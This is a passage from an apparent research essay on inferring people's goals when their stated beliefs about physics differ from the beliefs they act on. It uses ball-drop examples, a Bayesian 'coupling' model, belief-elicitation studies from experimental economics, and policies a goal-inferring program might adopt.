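The ball lands on A, since it travels 0.68 m as it falls. But the landing point alone doesn't answer the question, because two of the four combinations of goal and belief lead to the same release:

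| | Acts on the straight-down belief | Acts on correct physics |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants B** | Lets go above B | Lets go 0.68 m before B |
| **Wants A** | Lets go above A | Lets go above B |

The other two combinations both require the walker to have missed their planned release point by 0.68 m. If their timing has a standard deviation of a tenth of a second, or 15 cm of walking, a miss that large is about 30,000 times less likely than a release at the planned point, so we can ignore those combinations.

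Let c be the probability that someone who says objects fall straight down also acts on that belief. Suppose that the walker was equally likely to want either mark, and that what people want has no bearing on which physics they act on. Then

P(wants B) = ½c / (½c + ½(1 − c)) = c.

The probability that the walker wants B equals the *coupling* between statement and action, which is the probability that their statement describes the dynamics they acted on. If the coupling is 0.9, the walker probably wants B. If it is 0.5, A and B are equally likely. If it is 0.1, the walker probably wants A, even though they say the ball will land on B.

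When one goal is more likely from the start, the odds of B are the prior odds multiplied by c/(1 − c). If A is a waste bin and B is a bare patch of floor, we might think A is ten times as likely as B. A coupling of c = 0.8 then raises the probability of B to only 29%.

Existing studies leave the coupling for the walking drop largely unknown. About half of adults make the mistake on paper and about half make it in action, which fits any coupling from 0 (nobody makes it in both) to 1 (the same people make it in both). In Krist's study, children who judged that the ball would fall straight down dropped it later, which suggests that judgment and action are related. In the pendulum study, by contrast, none of the 15 students who drew a recognisable wrong path acted on the physics they drew. With so few people, though, a coupling as high as 0.18 would produce no matches one time in 20.

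The observer could ask the walker which mark they want, which is usually more useful than asking about physics. The link between the assumed belief and the inferred goal matters when nobody asked, or when the observer has only a record of what people did and some general evidence of what they believe.

### Walking faster

The observer doesn't need the walker's statement if the walker repeats the drop at 3 m/s. At that speed, the ball travels 1.35 m forward as it falls. A walker who wants B and expects the ball to fall straight down will let go above B again. A walker who wants A and correctly expects the ball to keep moving forward will let go 1.35 m before A, which is 0.68 m before B.

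One drop at this speed isn't conclusive, because a difference of a tenth of a second now moves the release by 30 cm. A release exactly above B is about 13 times as likely from someone who planned it as from someone who planned to let go 0.68 m earlier. Most statements would shift the odds less, since a statement would need a coupling of 0.93 to match that. Two such drops shift the odds by a factor of about 160. Raising the ball to 2 m at the original speed is a weaker test, because it separates the two release points by only 28 cm. One drop then shifts the odds by a factor of about 6.

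The proof cited by Rawat and Rust doesn't cover people who fail to notice that two environments differ. Here, though, that failure is useful evidence, because the observer is comparing only two beliefs, and only one of them predicts that the walker will let go in the same place at both speeds.

This works only because the list of possible explanations is short. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that some combination of goal and beliefs can explain any system's behaviour, if only trivially, and that in general many combinations can. The result holds even for an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, so adding more walking speeds can't solve the problem by itself. A walker who lets go above B at both speeds might understand the physics perfectly and want the ball to land 0.68 m past B when walking and 1.35 m past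 it when jogging. We dismiss this explanation because we assume that people rarely have such goals.

Habit is a more realistic alternative explanation. Someone who learned at walking pace to let go 0.68 m before a target, and kept the same lead when jogging, would let go above B at both speeds while aiming for A. The observer could check for this by giving them a single mark to hit at each speed.

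### A model with two beliefs

To apply the same reasoning to many people, who make errors both in what they say and in what they do, it helps to write the inference out. Let G be the goal, S the statement and X the release point. Let e be the dynamics behind the person's words and d the dynamics behind their action. Then

P(G | S, X) ∝ P(G) × Σ P(X | G, d) × P(d | e) × P(e | S),

where the sum covers every combination of d and e. The last term allows for people who misspeak or misunderstand the question. P(d | e) contains the coupling, which is the probability that d and e are the same. P(X | G, d) is a rule for how people choose, like the one Reddy and colleagues use, and allows for badly timed releases.

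Economists have used similar models. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, separate noise in people's beliefs from noise in their actions given those beliefs, and ask people for their beliefs several times in each game. The model above adds the possibility that people use one belief when they state a prediction and another when they act.

To estimate the coupling, a researcher needs a task with a known goal. They could ask people to drop a ball onto a mark and separately ask where a dropped ball would land. If 35 of the 50 people who say "straight down" release the ball above the mark, the coupling is about 0.7, plus or minus 0.13.

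It is tempting to skip this step and assume an answer. One assumption is that the two beliefs are identical, so that the coupling is 1. Another is that they are unrelated. The coupling then equals the share of all people who act on the straight-down belief, whatever they say. Suppose that this share is 50% and that the true coupling is 0.8. For people who say "straight down" and let go above B, the observer would conclude:

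| Assumption | Share who want B | Average point people want to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs identical | 100% | On B |
| Beliefs unrelated | 50% | 0.34 m past B |
| Coupling of 0.8 (correct) | 80% | 0.14 m past B |

More data, even ten thousand drops, would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove either error, because the observer misreads everyone in the group in the same way.

Assuming that people's stated beliefs are identical to the ones they act on causes the most error when the coupling is low. At a coupling of 0.1, the observer would be certain about everyone in the group but wrong about 90% of them. Watching the faster drop wouldn't correct the error. When someone who wants to hit A lets go 0.68 m before B, an observer who is sure that this person expects a vertical fall has to conclude that the person now wants to hit a different spot.

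Assuming that people's stated beliefs are unrelated to the beliefs they act on looks safer in the table only because half of all people act on each kind of physics. If 10% of people overall acted on the straight-down belief, the observer would estimate a 10% chance that a person wants B in a group where 80% do.

### How often choices fit stated beliefs

Experiments on people's physical beliefs seldom record statements and actions in a form that lets us link the two. Economists have come closer by studying games in which a player's best move depends on what they expect the other player to do.

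In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 students played a game 60 times in fixed pairs. Each player chose green or red. One player in each pair earned 6 points if both chose green, 5 if both chose red and 3 if they differed. If p is the chance that the opponent chooses green, this player earns an average of 3 + 3p from green and 5 − 2p from red, so green is better when p is above 40%.

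Before each round, players wrote down how likely the opponent was to choose each colour. They earned

10 × [1 − (1 − r)²] cents,

where r was the probability they had given to the colour the opponent then chose. Under this rule, a player earns most on average by reporting what they really expect.

Players made the best choice given their stated probabilities in 1,272 of 1,680 cases, or 76%. Random choices would have matched half the time. Nyarko and Schotter also inferred players' beliefs from the opponent's past moves, assuming that players expected the opponent either to repeat the last move or to play each move as often as before. Under either assumption, the inferred beliefs fitted only about 55% of choices.

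In the published counts, there were 434 cases where the stated belief favoured one colour and both inferred beliefs favoured the other. Players chose the colour favoured by the stated belief in 302 of them, or 70%. When all three beliefs favoured the same colour, players chose it 80% of the time, so stated beliefs predicted choices nearly as well when both inferred beliefs disagreed with them.

Players' stated predictions of their opponents' moves scored slightly worse than the average of past moves would have. Players earned $4.26 on average for their predictions and would have earned $4.43 by reporting that average. This is not a drawback for inferring goals, because an observer needs to know what the person expected, and a stated prediction can show that even when it is wrong.

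Nyarko and Schotter consider whether players chose their moves first and then stated beliefs to justify them. They cast doubt on one version of this, in which players acted on the average of past moves, because too many choices went against that average. Other versions remain possible. Similarly, a walker who answers after the drop might give an account that fits where they let go. That account would fit that drop, but perhaps not the next one at a different speed.

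Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less agreement. Players faced 14 games with three options each, and on average failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of them. The researchers fitted a single model to the choices and stated beliefs together, and rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent, even after allowing for random errors in people's decisions.

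The statements also reflected deeper strategic thinking than the choices did. According to the working-paper version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, people seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when predicting than when playing. Similarly, some walkers may know that a dropped ball keeps moving forward, and say so when asked, but not think of it while concentrating on a mark.

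### One uncertain belief or two different ones

Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven earlier studies in which between 52% and 89% of choices fitted the stated beliefs. They argue that much of the inconsistency comes from uncertainty. In their account, a person has no single probability in mind and makes a new estimate each time they need one, first to choose and then to state their belief.

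Suppose 80% of a person's estimates favour one of two options. Their choice and their statement will then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, even though both come from the same uncertain belief.

In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people chose among four labelled boxes. They won €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected person had picked in an earlier study. Before choosing, they saw from none to all 360 of the earlier choices. About 68% of their choices fitted the probabilities they then stated, and that share did not change overall when they saw more of the earlier choices. Wolff and Folli explain that information can make people less certain if it contradicts what they already thought.

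The researchers came up with this explanation after the expected effect failed to appear, so the main experiment is weak evidence for it. Their follow-up is better evidence because they made the prediction beforehand. They asked people for their probabilities again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, and people often gave different answers.

The rates at which choices match stated beliefs aren't directly comparable across games, because random choices match more often when there are fewer options. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people follow their stated belief in a share k of choices and choose at random in the rest. With n options, the observed rate is then k + (1 − k)/n.

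| Study | Options | Choices that fit the statement | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 57% |

The correction reverses the order of the first and third studies. The figure also varies widely between tasks, even when people make both responses in the same session and for money. A coupling measured in one game would therefore be a poor predictor of the coupling in another, and there is no obvious reason to expect physical tasks to vary less.

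Measuring a person's statements and actions more than once helps to distinguish one uncertain belief from two different beliefs. If two of the person's statements agree no more often than a statement and an action do, a single uncertain belief could explain the disagreement between statement and action. Uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain the pendulum results, because students' catches correlated at only 0.17 with their drawings but much more strongly with one another.

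Asking people about their beliefs can also change what they do next. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found this in a repeated game, but only for the player whose possible payoffs were very unequal. The published version adds that the change occurred only in early rounds, and only when people answered under a scoring rule. It also reports that beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves could predict choices better than stated beliefs did, contrary to Nyarko and Schotter's result. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking about beliefs had mostly insignificant effects.

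Asking someone about a dropped ball might make them think about its forward motion for the first time. A researcher could guard against this by asking half the participants before the drop and the rest after it.

### The same gamble in words and in movement

The model with two beliefs assumes that people want the same thing however they respond. *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (Wu, Delgado and Maloney, 2009) provides some evidence for this. In that study, the same people chose between gambles described by their odds and prizes, and between equivalent gambles that they could win by hitting a target.

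In one pair of gambles that Wu and colleagues give as an example, people could take a 96% chance of $30 or an 80% chance of $36. Both are worth $28.80 on average. The researchers found that people took more risks when the gambles involved movement. To find out why, they estimated how each person valued money and how each person weighted probabilities. They assumed that someone treats a probability p as if it were

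w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

If γ is 1, the person weights probabilities at their actual values. If γ is below 1, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and if it is above 1, they do the reverse.

If γ is 0.7 (a value chosen for illustration), someone who values money in proportion to its amount treats a 96% chance as 90% and an 80% chance as 70%. The gambles then seem worth about $27.00 and $25.40, so the person takes the safer one. If γ is 1.3, the same person treats those chances as 98% and 87%. The gambles then seem worth about $29.50 and $31.20, so the person takes the riskier one, even though their attitude to money hasn't changed.

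Wu and colleagues found the first pattern of weights for described gambles and the second for movement, but no systematic difference in how people valued money. An observer who assumed that people take probabilities at face value would wrongly conclude that the same person likes risk in one task and dislikes it in the other.

Someone may know that a chance is 80% and still give it too little weight, so a probability weight isn't necessarily a belief. For movements, a false belief is a plausible explanation. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* suggests that people who took too much risk in a timing task may have thought their responses varied less than they did. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* avoids confusing weights with beliefs by offering the same reward for every target. A consistent distortion of probabilities then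 can't change which target seems easiest to hit, so people's choices show which one they think is easiest.

It is also unclear whether movement caused the difference, because Wu and colleagues' two tasks also looked different. A later experiment on hidden odds suggests that appearance can matter more than movement. In *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing* (2016), Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun gave people a choice between an urn with an even mix of red and blue balls and an urn whose mix they couldn't see. Thirteen of the 16 people significantly favoured the known urn. When the same people chose between targets to hit, one of them partly or wholly covered, they tended to prefer the covered one.

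The researchers then kept the pictures of the targets but had a computer decide the outcome, so nobody had to hit anything. People's choices depended on how the options looked on the screen, and having to hit the target made no detectable difference.

### Four policies for choosing a belief

A program that can't estimate the coupling could infer the person's physical beliefs from actions with known goals, then use those beliefs for everything. It could instead rely on the person's stated predictions, or assume the person's physical beliefs are correct, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does. It could also use whichever measure of belief most resembles the behaviour it has to interpret.

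To see how these differ, take two people. Robin says that objects fall straight down but hits marks accurately when dropping a ball. Kim says that a dropped ball keeps moving forward but, given a mark to hit, lets go right above it. Each of them now either drops a ball above B or picks a written plan that says "let go above B". The four policies would infer the following goals:

| Policy | Robin drops above B | Robin picks the plan | Kim drops above B | Kim picks the plan |
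|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust actions | A | A | B | B |
| Trust statements | B | B | A | A |
| Assume true physics | A | A | A | A |
| Match the format | A | B | B | A |

For throws and drops, inferring a person's goal from their stated beliefs often gives the wrong answer. Suppose a child pushes a ball off a 1 m ledge at 2.2 m/s, the right speed for a target 1 m away, but the child's stated judgments ignore the height of the ledge. If a program assumed that those judgments guided the push, and that the child always used the speeds suited to a 0.5 m ledge, it would infer a target only 0.71 m away. Piaget's children hit a target with a sling but couldn't correctly say where they had let go, so it would also be a mistake to infer their goal from the release points they reported.

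Assuming that a person's beliefs match true physics works for the child on the ledge, but not for Kim or for an astronaut who reaches too early for a ball. A program that makes this assumption also has little basis for offering help, because it treats the outcome as roughly what the person wanted. A robot following this policy would leave Kim's ball alone even if it could nudge the ball back onto B.

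The robot could use an estimate of how likely the person is to want B to decide whether to nudge the ball. If spoiling a good drop is as bad as failing to rescue a poor one, the robot should nudge the ball whenever that probability is above 0.5. If spoiling a good drop is four times as bad, it should nudge the ball only when the probability is above 0.8.

Relying on the beliefs implied by a person's actions works best for drops when the program has data on similar drops the same person made with known goals. Even then, the fitted beliefs can become outdated, as they would have for the children on the conveyor belt.

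Choices between described plans are different, because the person has to work out from words what each plan would do. For example, an aeroplane is carrying food to a village at 50 m/s, 100 m above the ground. Ignoring air resistance, a package travels about 226 m forward as it falls. Someone on the ground chooses a plan to release it directly over the village instead of 226 m earlier. If the program assumes that their beliefs match true physics, it will infer that they want the food to land in a field beyond the village. If it instead infers their beliefs from their skill at dropping balls, and they are like Robin, it will make the same mistake. Their stated belief that objects fall straight down explains the choice much better.

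Even if stated beliefs are the right ones to use for choices made in words, they may match those choices far from perfectly. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players stated their beliefs and made their choices about the same games, and the two still disagreed almost half the time. It is better to state the outcome in the plan. If readers believe a plan's statement that the package will land in the village, their own beliefs about physics no longer matter.

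The same is true when people rate outcomes they are shown. If a person watches a film of a ball coming to rest on B and says how good that result is, they don't have to predict anything, so all four policies should give the same answer.

But the film has to hold on the ball's final position, with both marks in view. Otherwise, viewers who misperceive a carried object as falling vertically, as many do, might rate a drop highly because they think the ball fell onto B. If the film stops while the ball is in the air, viewers have to predict where it will land, and their drawings and their own throws may both differ from what they expect from a moving picture. The closest measure of that expectation would be a cross they draw where they think that ball will land.

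### How far a similar format can be trusted

No study has established that format matching infers people's goals better than the other policies. The argument for it is that people draw on different knowledge for tasks with different demands, so the best evidence of the belief behind a response is another response to a task with similar demands. The pendulum results are consistent with this, and so are the games in which players mostly acted on the probabilities they had just written down.

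The main objection is that a person's actions in one task often don't predict their actions in another. Children who can push a ball accurately off a ledge can't necessarily use a slingshot. People followed the Newtonian rule when they slid a puck by hand, but not at first when they pressed a key. All of these tasks involve sending an object towards a target, and a program that sorted behaviour into "words" and "actions" would class them all as "actions".

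Attitudes to risk also differ between movements. In *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2015) had people choose between safer and riskier targets, which they would reach with an arm or by leaning their whole body, both at ground level and on a raised platform. At ground level, people took more risks when leaning than when reaching. On the platform, the changes varied from person to person, but when leaning, people overweighted small probabilities more than they had on the ground. Wu and colleagues' study found such overweighting typical of described gambles. A program that had learned how someone weighs risks when reaching with an arm could therefore be wrong about how they weigh risks on a ladder.

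These tasks may not have been similar enough for format matching. Leaning over an edge carries a risk of falling that reaching doesn't, and a slingshot has an elastic band whose strength people have to guess. But the policy needs a measure of similarity that researchers fix before they see the results. Otherwise they can explain every failure by pointing to some difference between the tasks. It is also easy to pick the wrong feature. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, the pictures on the screen mattered more than whether people hit a target or watched a computer draw from an urn, though most people would have guessed the opposite.

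A direct test would have the same people drop a ball while walking, push one off a ledge, place a bucket under a falling ball, choose between written plans and draw the ball's path, all with known goals. Before collecting data, the researchers would rank the pairs of tasks by how similar they are in display, movement and prior practice. If format matching is right, more similar pairs should have higher couplings. The experiment would also show which kind of similarity matters, and so which readout a program should use when it can't test a person on the task itself.
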